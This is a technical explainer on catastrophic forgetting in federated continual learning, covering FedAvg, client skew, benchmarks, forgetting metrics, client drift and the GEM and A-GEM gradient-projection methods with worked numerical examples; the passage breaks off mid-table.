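# Catastrophic forgetting in federated continual learning and gradient-projection methods

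## Continual learning, federated learning and how forgetting is measured

In federated continual learning, many participants train one shared model on a sequence of tasks without sharing their data. It combines two fields that developed separately. In federated learning, the participants, called clients, send model updates to a central server but not the data behind them. In continual learning, the data change over time, and the model has to learn from new data without losing what it learned before. When neural networks learn something new, they tend to lose earlier skills quickly and almost completely, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Gradient-projection methods try to prevent it by removing from each update the component that would harm earlier tasks.

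A neural network has a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights $w$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss points in the direction the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Training repeats this thousands of times.

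Each training step uses only the current batch. This is harmless when every batch mixes examples of everything the network should know. But when the network trains on task 1 alone and then task 2 alone, the later steps lower the loss on task 2 regardless of their effect on task 1. Researchers expected this to cause only mild damage. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

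In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a small neural network can rapidly forget what it has learned when it is trained on new material. They taught the network the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had them all right, then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the share of correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth trial. People who learn a new set of word pairs after an old one also forget some of the old pairs, but gradually, and McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because of this contrast. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reported the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a different family of memory models.

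The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity. French attributes it to the single set of shared weights, which also lets the network generalise. This creates a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. Freezing every weight gives perfect stability but no plasticity, while plain gradient descent strongly favours plasticity. Companies mostly avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on all their old and new data, but this is expensive, and in federated learning nobody holds all the data.

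### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning began with phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train on the photos people take and the text they type, passwords included, without collecting any of it. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends them the current global weights $w_t$.
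2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data, in batches, for $E$ passes over the data.
3. The client sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ back to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the next round starts from the result:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients taking part. If all clients take part and each makes a single step on its whole dataset, averaging their models is exactly one step of gradient descent on the pooled data. FedAvg lets each client make many steps between averages because communication is limited, and McMahan and colleagues used this to cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, the extra steps can make client models move apart between averages,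 which is known as client drift.

Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally give a usable network. When the same team trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points, their average was far worse than either model. When the two models shared a starting point, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model, although each had seen only its own 600 examples. This is why every FedAvg round begins by sending out a common model.

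The raw data stay on the clients because the server needs only the average of the clients' messages. This improves privacy but does not guarantee it. For a simple word-count model, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words a user typed. Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' messages, partly prevents this leakage. In continual learning, the obvious remedy for forgetting is to mix old data with new, but each client can do this only with its own data and only with as much old data as it has room to keep.

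### Unequal clients

If training examples were assigned to clients at random, the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID), and each client's loss would equal the global loss in expectation. Real users differ, so their data are non-IID, and a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the global loss that the clients are jointly trying to minimize.

Benchmark datasets are not divided among users, so experimenters have to create uneven splits themselves. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how even the proportions are. If three clients share 300 pictures of cats, a draw with $\alpha = 100$ might give them 98, 105 and 97 pictures, while a draw with $\alpha = 0.1$ might give them 291, 0 and 9. On a real dataset, *Recovering Labels from Local Updates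 in Federated Learning* (2024) shows clients with only two or three classes each at $\alpha = 0.05$ and a much more balanced mix at $\alpha = 5$.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, measured how skew in clients' data affects FedAvg. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 training images each. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, accuracy fell to around 35% as clients approached one class each, compared with 86.0% for a model trained centrally. Adding momentum at the server, a running accumulation of past updates, kept accuracy above 75%. The experiment had no sequence of tasks, so skew can greatly reduce accuracy even without forgetting between tasks.

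The meaning of $\alpha$ varies between papers. Hsu and colleagues draw a mix of classes for each client, from a distribution that divides $\alpha$ among the classes. Others, as in the cat example, draw a mix of clients for each class, and every client gets the full $\alpha$. *Buffer-based Gradient Projection for Continual Federated Learning* (Dai, Sohn and colleagues, 2024), which proposes the projection method Fed-A-GEM, draws a mix of classes for each client with $\alpha = 0.3$ and calls the resulting difference between clients moderate. Most people would call it severe, because with ten equally common classes, the formula as printed means that two images picked at random from one client share a class about 79% of the time, compared with 10% if all clients had the same mix of classes.

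*HERO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark library, avoids the ambiguity by measuring the skew it produces. The average divergence between clients' class mixes, which is zero if they are identical, is 0.01 at $\alpha = 100$, 0.03 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.31 at $\alpha = 0.1$. *HERO* also varies the order in which different clients meet the tasks, which $\alpha$ does not affect.

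### Three test settings and their benchmarks

The difficulty of a sequence of tasks depends a good deal on what information the model has at test time. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) sorted the field's experiments into three settings and illustrated them with split MNIST, in which a network learns handwritten digits two at a time (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).

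In task-incremental learning, the network is given the task at test time, so it only has to choose between that task's classes, such as the digits 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the network is not given the task, but the possible answers are the same for every task, here "even" or "odd", and only the inputs change. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new classes, and the network must choose among all ten digits without being told which task's pair of digits the image belongs to.

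The same plain network, trained on the five pairs in order with no protection, averaged 87% accuracy in the task-incremental setting, 59% in the domain-incremental one and 20% in the class-incremental one. Training on all the data together gave at least 98% in every setting, so these differences come from learning in sequence. The ranking of methods also depends on the setting. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, reached 98.6% in the task-incremental setting, where the task is given at test time, but only 64% in the domain-incremental one, and it failed completely in the class-incremental one.

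The choice of the fairest test setting is partly a matter of taste. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) argue for the class-incremental setting because telling the model which task an example belongs to is extra supervision that a deployed system may not get. If each task has only one class, the task label identifies the correct class.

All three settings describe conditions at test time. They don't specify whether the learner receives a signal during training when a new task begins. Many methods need this signal to determine when to save a copy of the model or refresh their stored data.

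Four benchmarks are common in the federated literature. Split CIFAR-10 and split CIFAR-100 divide the classes of an image dataset into groups and present one group at a time. In each task, rotated MNIST rotates all the digits by a different angle, and permuted MNIST scrambles their pixels in a different fixed pattern. The table uses the versions that Dai and colleagues ran with ten clients. It gives the score from random guessing, the score of a model that is perfect on the last task but has retained nothing from the others, and FedAvg's score with no protection against forgetting.

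| Benchmark | Setting | Tasks | Guessing | Last task only | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | task-incremental | 5 of 2 classes | 50% | 60% | 70.6% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | class-incremental | 5 of 2 classes | 10% | 20% | 17.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | task-incremental | 10 of 10 classes | 10% | 19% | 47.7% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | class-incremental | 10 of 10 classes | 1% | 10% | 8.8% |
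| Rotated MNIST | domain-incremental | 10 rotations | 10% | 19% | 68.0% |
| Permuted MNIST | domain-incremental | 10 permutations | 10% | 19% | 25.9% |

"Last task only" is a more useful floor than chance. In the class-incremental setting, a network that has forgotten everything scores zero on old tasks, which is worse than chance, because it assigns every input to one of the newest classes. The two class-incremental results are what a network would get with about 87% accuracy on the newest classes and zero on the rest. Rotated MNIST is much easier than permuted MNIST, probably because a digit looks much the same at different angles, while two pixel permutations have nothing in common.

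Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On the same class-incremental split of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, Nguyen and colleagues report 37.4% for FedAvg in their easiest configuration and 22.7% in their hardest, both far above the 8.8% in the table. Protocol differences other than client skew must account for much of that gap. The number of tasks also affects scores. Some experimenters split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, which raises the accuracy of random guessing to 20% when the model is told which task each test image comes from.

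### Final average accuracy, forgetting and backward transfer

The standard measures all come from one table of test accuracies. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

Forgetting, in the form Chaudhry and colleagues gave it, is the average drop from the best accuracy a task reached before the final stage to its accuracy at the end:

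$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\Big)$$

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compares the final accuracy with the accuracy just after the model learned the task:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\big)$$

Take an invented run with three tasks of ten classes each, where the test names the task:

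| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After training on task 2 | 84% | 78% | 12% |
| After training on task 3 | 60% | 70% | 82% |

Final average accuracy is (60 + 70 + 82) / 3, or 70.7%. Task 1 fell 24 points, from a peak of 84% to 60%, and task 2 fell 8, so average forgetting is 16 points. For task 1, backward transfer instead uses the accuracy right after the task was learned, which was 80%. Average backward transfer is therefore (−20 − 8) / 2, or −14 points. The four points that task 1 gained from learning task 2 and lost during training on task 3 count toward forgetting but not backward transfer.

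Papers define forgetting differently, so the definition needs checking in each one. Nguyen and colleagues average over all $T$ tasks, including the last. Accuracy on that task has had no time to decline if every client learns the tasks in the same order. On the invented table, their formula gives 10.7 points, while the one above gives 16. They also report the final accuracy of the worst-off 10% of clients, since a good average can hide clients for which the shared model works badly.

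No single one of these numbers is enough to judge a method. A model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as a model that scores 100% and 0%, although the first shows only plasticity and the second only stability. A model that never learns anything has a forgetting score of zero. The diagonal of the table (80, 78 and 82 in the example) shows how well the model had learned each task just after training on it. Chaudhry and colleagues measure lost plasticity as intransigence, which is the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data so far minus the diagonal entry for the task.

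A deeper objection is that a fall in accuracy is not the same as a loss of knowledge. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting as a loss of learned information and separates it from success at a task. French describes earlier work by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later studies found that this was not true of all forgetting. The FedAvg results on split CIFAR-100 suggest something similar. The two settings differ only in whether the model is given the task's identity at test time. Without it, accuracy is 8.8%, no better than a model that knew only the newest classes could get. With it, accuracy is 47.7%, so even if the model were perfect on the newest task, it must have averaged about 42% on the nine older ones, against 10% for guessing. The network could still tell many old classes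 apart within their own task, which class-incremental accuracy did not show.

### Families of remedy

Replay mixes old examples into the training on new data, taking them from a small buffer or from a generator trained to imitate them. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss for changing the weights or outputs that earlier tasks depend on. Methods with separate parameters give each task its own part of the network, which prevents interference but usually requires the network to grow or the task to be identified at test time. Gradient projection leaves the loss unchanged and removes from each update the component that conflicts with directions recorded from earlier tasks.

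Categories of continual learning methods overlap. A-GEM, the projection method that Fed-A-GEM builds on, gets its reference direction from a buffer of old examples. Dai and colleagues therefore list it under replay, while van de Ven and colleagues class such methods as changes to the optimiser. The buffer affects memory use and privacy under either classification. In Fed-A-GEM, each client keeps its own buffer, which holds 200 examples by default.

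## Why models forget when clients hold different data

When one network trains on a sequence of tasks, whether an update harms an old task depends, to a first approximation, on the angle between the gradients of the old and new tasks. The same relationship explains much of what goes wrong when clients train on different data, because an update from one client can harm the model's performance on another client's data, just as training on a new task can harm an old one.

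### The first-order rule

Suppose a model has learned an old task with loss $L_{\text{old}}$ and now trains on a new task with loss $L_{\text{new}}$. Write $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ for the gradients of the two losses at the current weights $w$. One step of gradient descent on the new task moves the weights to $w - \eta g_{\text{new}}$, and a Taylor expansion gives the old loss at that point:

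$$L_{\text{old}}(w - \eta g_{\text{new}}) = L_{\text{old}}(w) - \eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^\top H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}} + \dots$$

The inner product $g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. It is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and negative when the angle is more. The Hessian $H_{\text{old}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss and describes its curvature. When $\eta$ is small, the terms with $\eta^2$ and higher powers matter little, so the old loss changes by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$. If the inner product is negative, the old loss rises and the model forgets. If it is positive, training on the new task also improves the old one.

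*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer and interference between any two training examples by the sign of the dot product of their gradients, so the definition needs no boundary between tasks. It is also symmetric, so if learning example A harms performance on example B, learning B harms performance on A.

The rule applies to the step the optimiser takes, which may not follow the current gradient. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, state it for an arbitrary update direction $u$, where the old loss changes by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot u$. The difference matters for optimisers with momentum, which mix older gradients into every step. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, taught small language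 models to classify the sentiment of sentences and then the topics of news stories. In all 13 runs that they replayed step by step, the current gradients on balance helped keep the old answers probable, while the accumulated older gradients made them less probable. Most of the large jumps in old-task loss that they sampled were visible in the first-order term, provided they computed it from the full update. A method that checks only the current gradient could therefore let a harmful step through.

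### A two-parameter example

Suppose training on an old task has left a two-weight model at $(w_1, w_2) = (2, 0)$. The old loss is $L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, which is zero anywhere on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The new loss is $L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2$, which is zero whenever $w_1 = 0$. The point $(0, 2)$ solves both tasks.

The new gradient is $(w_1, 0)$, so gradient descent shrinks $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The model moves from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$, where the new loss is zero and the old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-2)^2 = 2$. It forgets the old task even though it could fit both, because minimizing the new loss does not raise $w_2$.

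The first step starts at $(2, 0)$, where the old loss is at its minimum. The old gradient is zero there, so its inner product with the new gradient is also zero and the first-order rule predicts no damage. With $\eta = 0.1$, the step goes to $(1.8, 0)$ and the old loss rises to 0.02, entirely from the curvature term. At the new point, the old gradient is $(-0.2, -0.2)$ and the new gradient is $(1.8, 0)$. Their inner product is $-0.36$, so the rule predicts a rise of 0.036 for the second step, but the true rise is 0.052. Over the whole run, the first-order terms, recomputed at every step, add up to about 1.89 of the total damage of 2.

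Viewed from the starting point, where the old loss has zero gradient, all of the final loss of 2 comes from curvature. Much the same is true of any well-learned task, so *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) relates forgetting to how sharply the old loss curves around its minimum and how far later training moves the weights.

*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured how much slope and curvature each contributed to forgetting on pairs of two-class image tasks. When a network had learned the first task to at least 97% accuracy, that task's leftover gradient was only 2–7% as large as the second task's gradient. Twenty steps into the second task, the slope measured at the end of the first accounted for 10–35% of the estimated damage, and curvature accounted for the rest. In a small network that reached only 78% accuracy, the leftover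 gradient was 38–94% as large as the new one, and slope accounted for 57% of the damage in the setting where the network forgot slowly. These were small networks trained without momentum, so the exact shares may not carry over to larger models.

This example shows why a method should recompute the old loss gradient during training. A method that stored the gradient once, at $(2, 0)$, would have stored zero and never corrected an update. Recomputing it from old examples reveals the conflict from the second step on, and projection then moves the model close to $(0, 2)$, as later sections show.

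### Client drift

Forgetting can also happen between clients, with another client's data taking the place of the old task. During local training, client $k$ follows only the gradient of its own loss. If that gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient on client $j$'s data, client $k$'s model gets worse on client $j$'s data, even if neither client's data change.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022) observed this directly in *Acceleration of Federated Learning with Alleviated Forgetting in Local Training*. They measured the global model's loss on data from clients that had participated in one round. In the next round, other clients trained that model on their own data, and the team measured the resulting models' loss on the earlier clients' data. On handwritten digits and letters split unevenly between clients, the loss was much larger after local training.

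Client drift builds up over many local steps. *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026) attributes this drift to a mismatch between the gradient a client follows and the gradient of the global loss. The mismatch grows as the clients' data become more different. Averaging the clients' weights does not necessarily cancel the drift. Suppose two clients train a model with a single weight $w$, and their losses are $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 10)^2$ and $2w^2$. The average of the two losses is lowest at $w = 2$, where it is 20. If each client takes one small step per round, FedAvg ends up at 2. If each client trains until it reaches its own minimum, the clients return 10 and 0, and the server averages them to 5. Every later round gives 5 again, where the average loss is 31.25.

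This example has no sampling noise and both clients take part in every round, so the drift must have another cause. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) cites a general proof that drift persists under these conditions. It also cites convergence guarantees for FedAvg on non-IID data under certain assumptions, so drift does not always prevent convergence.

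### Local and global forgetting

A client's model can forget something that the averaged model keeps. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in weights that client $k$ sends back. The server applies the weighted average of these changes, so to first order the old loss of the global model changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot \Delta_k.$$

Each client's update raises or lowers the global model's old loss in proportion to the client's weight. Suppose three clients have equal weights. Two of them train only on the new task, and their updates would each raise the old loss by 0.3. If the third still has old examples and its update would lower the old loss by 0.6, the effects cancel, and forgetting occurs only in the local models. If the third client's buffer is small and its update lowers the old loss by only 0.15, the global model's old loss rises by 0.15.

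This forgetting is hard to prevent because the relevant $g_{\text{old}}$ in the formula is the gradient on all clients' old data, and each client can compute only the part that comes from its own. Fed-A-GEM addresses this gap with a shared reference gradient, which a later section tests on a two-client example.

Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024), in *Flashback*, looked for forgetting during both local training and server averaging. They trained on CIFAR-10 with heavily skewed client data and compared the accuracy on each class for the global model, each client model after local training, and the new average. Client models got worse at classes the global model had recognised, which the team calls local forgetting. The new average got worse at classes that individual clients had recognised, which they call aggregation forgetting. Some aggregation forgetting is dilution, since one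 client's gain on a class shrinks when the server averages it with models that gained nothing. The team suspects that averaging networks weight by weight also contributes, because it can combine units that do different jobs in different models.

Because gains on some classes can offset losses on others in the average, Aljahdali and colleagues measure round forgetting, which counts only the drops:

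$$F_t = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \min\big(0,\; A_t^c - A_{t-1}^c\big)$$

Here $A_t^c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ after round $t$, and $C$ is the number of classes. If accuracy falls by 30 points on one of two classes and rises by 30 on the other, $F_t$ is 15 points. Their experiments had no sequence of tasks, so the forgetting came from skew alone.

Below, local forgetting means a loss of earlier knowledge in a client's model during its own training, and global forgetting means such a loss in the averaged model. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the terms by cause: local forgetting comes from the imbalance between old and new classes at one client, and global forgetting from different imbalances across clients.

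### Old data that only some clients keep

Each client can store only a few old examples. Dong and colleagues point out that clients who join late with new classes can make the global model forget more. Once most clients have deleted their data from an early task, how well the global model retains that task depends on the few clients that kept some of the data, and on whether the server picks them for training.

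Partial participation makes this worse. If the server picks a quarter of the clients at random each round, a given client misses three rounds in four on average, and has about a 24% chance of missing any five in a row. During those rounds its old examples have no influence on training. The mix of data also changes with the choice of clients, even when no client's data change. *FedEve* (2025) calls this period drift and separates it from client drift by experiment. One condition pools the sampled clients' data and reshuffles them evenly among those clients, so the clients have similar data but their combined data still vary from round to round.

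Methods that correct for skew between clients do not necessarily handle data that change over time. Ojewale, Chis and colleagues (2026) found in *FlashbackCL* that Flashback, which Aljahdali and colleagues designed to counter skew, becomes harmful when the data shift. Flashback uses a running count of the examples seen in each class to estimate what the global model knows. The count never falls, so it keeps pulling the model toward an outdated mix of classes. Ojewale and colleagues let the count decay, adjusted the data used for training at the server, and gave each client a class-balanced buffer, with larger buffers for clients that participate rarely. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and a changing class mix, these changes raised final accuracy from about 52% to between 56% and 58%, and the buffer contributed most of the gain.

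Clients may also meet the tasks in different orders. One client's new task may then be another's old one, and averaging across clients mixes updates for several tasks. This could help, because clients still on an early task supply fresh gradients for it, or it could hurt, because the clients' updates conflict more. *Improving Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning via Spatio-Temporal Gradient Matching* (2025) considers an extreme case in which tasks come from so large a pool that two clients may share none. Many methods still avoid the problem. For example, *Historical Gradient Reconstruction for Adaptive Federated Continual Learning* (2026) notes that clients can be on different tasks at the same time but develops its method for a shared task order.

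### Forgetting on voice-assistant data

Most of this evidence comes from image datasets that researchers split into artificial tasks. In *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Federated Learning*, Dupuy, Majmudar and colleagues (2023) used 50 weeks of de-identified, transcribed requests to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which changed naturally over time. They divided the 50 weeks into ten five-week windows, using four weeks of each for training and one for testing. In each round, 800 of 10,000 randomly chosen devices each made one training pass over their own data. The model was BERT-base, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words.

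They measure forgetting by loss. For a dataset $X$, a model $w$ and the set $\mathcal{C}$ of earlier models,

$$\text{FgT}(X, \mathcal{C}, w) = L(X, w) - \min_{w' \in \mathcal{C}} L(X, w').$$

This is how much worse the current model does on $X$ than the best earlier model did. It is negative if the current model does better than all the earlier ones. The second term does not depend on $w$, so minimising forgetting on old data is the same as minimising the ordinary loss on that data. This is the argument for replay, and for keeping a buffer that resembles a uniform sample of past data.

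The best buffer held 100 past examples per device. Even ten examples helped, but a thousand made the final model worse, because old examples then outnumbered new ones on most devices and the model overfitted to them. With no buffer, the forgetting score for the first window was about 0.45 higher than for the last, and with 100 examples the gap fell to about 0.2. Sampling at random from whatever a device currently held gradually lost examples from the earliest windows. The two best strategies explicitly controlled the share of older examples, and their final models beat a model trained on all ten windows at once. Penalising changes to the weights worked less well and required each device to store a full copy of the previous model, around 100 million numbers.

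This is good evidence that modest buffers work on real federated data, but it doesn't show what causes forgetting. Ojewale and colleagues cite the study as showing that forgetting grows with both skew between clients and change over time, but the experiment varied neither of these. It compared methods for reducing forgetting on one stream of data.

### Varying skew and task order separately

*HERO*, the benchmark library that Nguyen and colleagues published in July 2026, varies both data skew and task order across clients. Its main experiments use 20 clients and ten tasks, with 40 rounds per task and five clients in each round. The parameter $\alpha$ controls skew, and $\rho$ controls how differently the clients order their tasks. At $\rho = 0$, all clients follow the same order. At $\rho = 1$, two clients disagree about the order of 49% of task pairs on average, which is almost what random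 orders would give. Changing $\rho$ only reorders the data each client already has, so its effect can be separated from that of skew.

The table shows FedAvg's results on CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting. The last column is the final accuracy of the worst-off 10% of clients (two clients here).

| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\rho$ | Final average accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Worst-off clients |
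|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100 | 0 | 37.4% | 57.2 | 34.5% |
| Skew only | 0.1 | 0 | 29.4% | 66.4 | 19.0% |
| Order mismatch only | 100 | 1 | 27.6% | 69.6 | 23.7% |
| Hardest | 0.1 | 1 | 22.7% | 72.8 | 13.2% |

Different task orders across clients lower FedAvg's accuracy by almost ten points on their own, more than severe skew does, and they also cause more forgetting. Skew does more harm to the worst-off clients, lowering their accuracy by 15.5 points, compared with 10.8 for different task orders. Together, the two lower accuracy by 14.7 points, which is less than the sum of their separate effects, presumably because once one has lowered accuracy, less remains for the other to reduce.

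During training, Nguyen and colleagues test each client's tasks against only the classes that client has seen so far, but the final test uses all 100 classes. Part of the measured forgetting therefore comes from the test getting harder. Plain averaging added only two or three points over clients that trained alone, which reached 34.2% in the easiest setting and 20.7% in the hardest.

The best method depends on the setting. FedCBDR, which balances replay across classes, leads the ten methods in the easiest setting with 53.9%, ahead of TagFed, which traces tasks that recur across clients, with 50.7%. In the hardest setting, TagFed leads with 42.8% and FedCBDR falls to third with 39.7%. Order mismatch seems to cause this change. With skew alone, FedCBDR still has the higher average accuracy, 45.9% to 44.1%, but with order mismatch alone, TagFed leads by 45.5% to 41.1%. The method of Dong and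 colleagues drops from third in the easiest setting to sixth in the hardest. The best method when all clients change tasks together may therefore not be the best once they stop doing so.

*HERO* still assumes that every client eventually encounters every task and that all clients progress at the same speed. Its main comparison includes no gradient-projection method. The library lists one, federated orthogonal training, but Nguyen and colleagues report no accuracy for it in these settings.

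## GEM and A-GEM: constraining updates with gradients from past tasks

To first order, a gradient step does not increase the loss on an old task if the step's gradient has a non-negative inner product with that task's gradient. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, checks this condition for every past task before each update. Averaged GEM (A-GEM), introduced a year later, makes a single check for all past tasks together. Both methods assume a single learner that stores examples from its past tasks.

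### One constraint for each past task

GEM divides its memory into one buffer per task. With room for $M$ examples and $T$ tasks, each buffer $\mathcal{M}_k$ holds $M/T$ examples, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato simply kept the last ones from each task. While learning task $t$, the learner should lower the loss on the new data without raising the loss on any buffer above its value at the end of the previous task:

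$$\min_w \; \ell(w, \text{new data}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(w, \mathcal{M}_k) \le \ell(w_{t-1}, \mathcal{M}_k) \;\text{ for every } k < t$$

Here $w_{t-1}$ denotes the weights at the end of task $t-1$. Because the constraints are inequalities, losses on past tasks can decrease, which methods that hold the old predictions fixed do not allow.

Two observations make the problem manageable. If no single step raises a buffer's loss, that loss cannot end above its starting value, so the learner needs no copy of the old model. And if the step is small, the sign of an inner product shows whether the loss will rise. Each training step then goes as follows:

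1. Compute the gradient $g$ on the current batch.
2. Compute the gradient $g_k$ on each past task's buffer.
3. If $g \cdot g_k \ge 0$ for every past task, use $g$ unchanged.
4. Otherwise, replace $g$ with the closest vector $\tilde g$ that satisfies every constraint:

$$\min_{\tilde g} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde g - g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } k < t$$

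### The quadratic program and its dual

Step 4 requires solving a quadratic program, a problem of minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints. It has one unknown per weight, or 1,109,240 for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100. An equivalent problem, called the dual, has one unknown per past task.

Let $G$ be the matrix whose rows are the past-task gradients $g_1, \dots, g_{t-1}$, and attach a multiplier $v_k \ge 0$ to each constraint. The Lagrangian is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde g - g\|^2 - v^\top G \tilde g$, and setting its derivative with respect to $\tilde g$ to zero gives $\tilde g = g + G^\top v$. Substituting this back leaves a problem in $v$ alone:

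$$\min_{v \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} v^\top G G^\top v + (Gg)^\top v$$

In the original GEM paper, $G$ has a minus sign, which looks like a mistake because the formulas then push the update the wrong way. The signs here match those in *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (Tekmen, Yin and Tong, 2026).

The solution adds to $g$ just enough of each past gradient to remove the conflicts. A task whose constraint is strictly satisfied gets a multiplier of zero. With 20 tasks there are at most 19 multipliers, so solving the program takes little compute compared with step 2, which computes a separate gradient for every past task.

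Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also add a constant margin $\gamma$ to every multiplier, because they found that this favoured backward transfer. The margin adds $\gamma \sum_k g_k$ to the update, which is a gradient descent step on the old losses. GEM with a positive margin therefore does some direct training on its buffers. They searched values from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 for all three benchmarks, so the margin is not negligible.

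### A-GEM's single constraint

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the $t-1$ constraints with one. The learner pools the buffers, draws a random batch from the pool and computes its gradient, the reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. The update only has to avoid raising the average loss over past tasks:

$$\min_{\tilde g} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde g - g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$$

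With a single constraint the dual has one unknown, $\alpha \ge 0$, and $\tilde g = g + \alpha g_{\text{ref}}$. The dual objective is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero or positive, the minimum is at $\alpha = 0$ and the update stays as it is. If it is negative, setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha = -\,g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} / g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$, and so

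$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

This removes the component of $g$ that points against the reference gradient, so $\tilde g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} = 0$. At each step, A-GEM computes and stores one extra gradient instead of one per past task.

### A conflict that the average cancels out

Suppose two past tasks have gradients $g_1 = (-1, 1)$ and $g_2 = (3, 1)$, and the new task's gradient is $g = (1, 0)$. The inner products are $g \cdot g_1 = -1$ and $g \cdot g_2 = 3$, so the update would harm task 1 and help task 2.

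A reference batch that represents both tasks equally gives $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 1)$. Its inner product with $g$ is 1, so A-GEM leaves the update unchanged. GEM requires $\tilde g \cdot g_1 \ge 0$. The dual solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, so the update becomes $(1, 0) + 0.5 \times (-1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)$. The table gives the first-order change in each loss, in units of the learning rate $\eta$.

| | A-GEM | GEM without margin |
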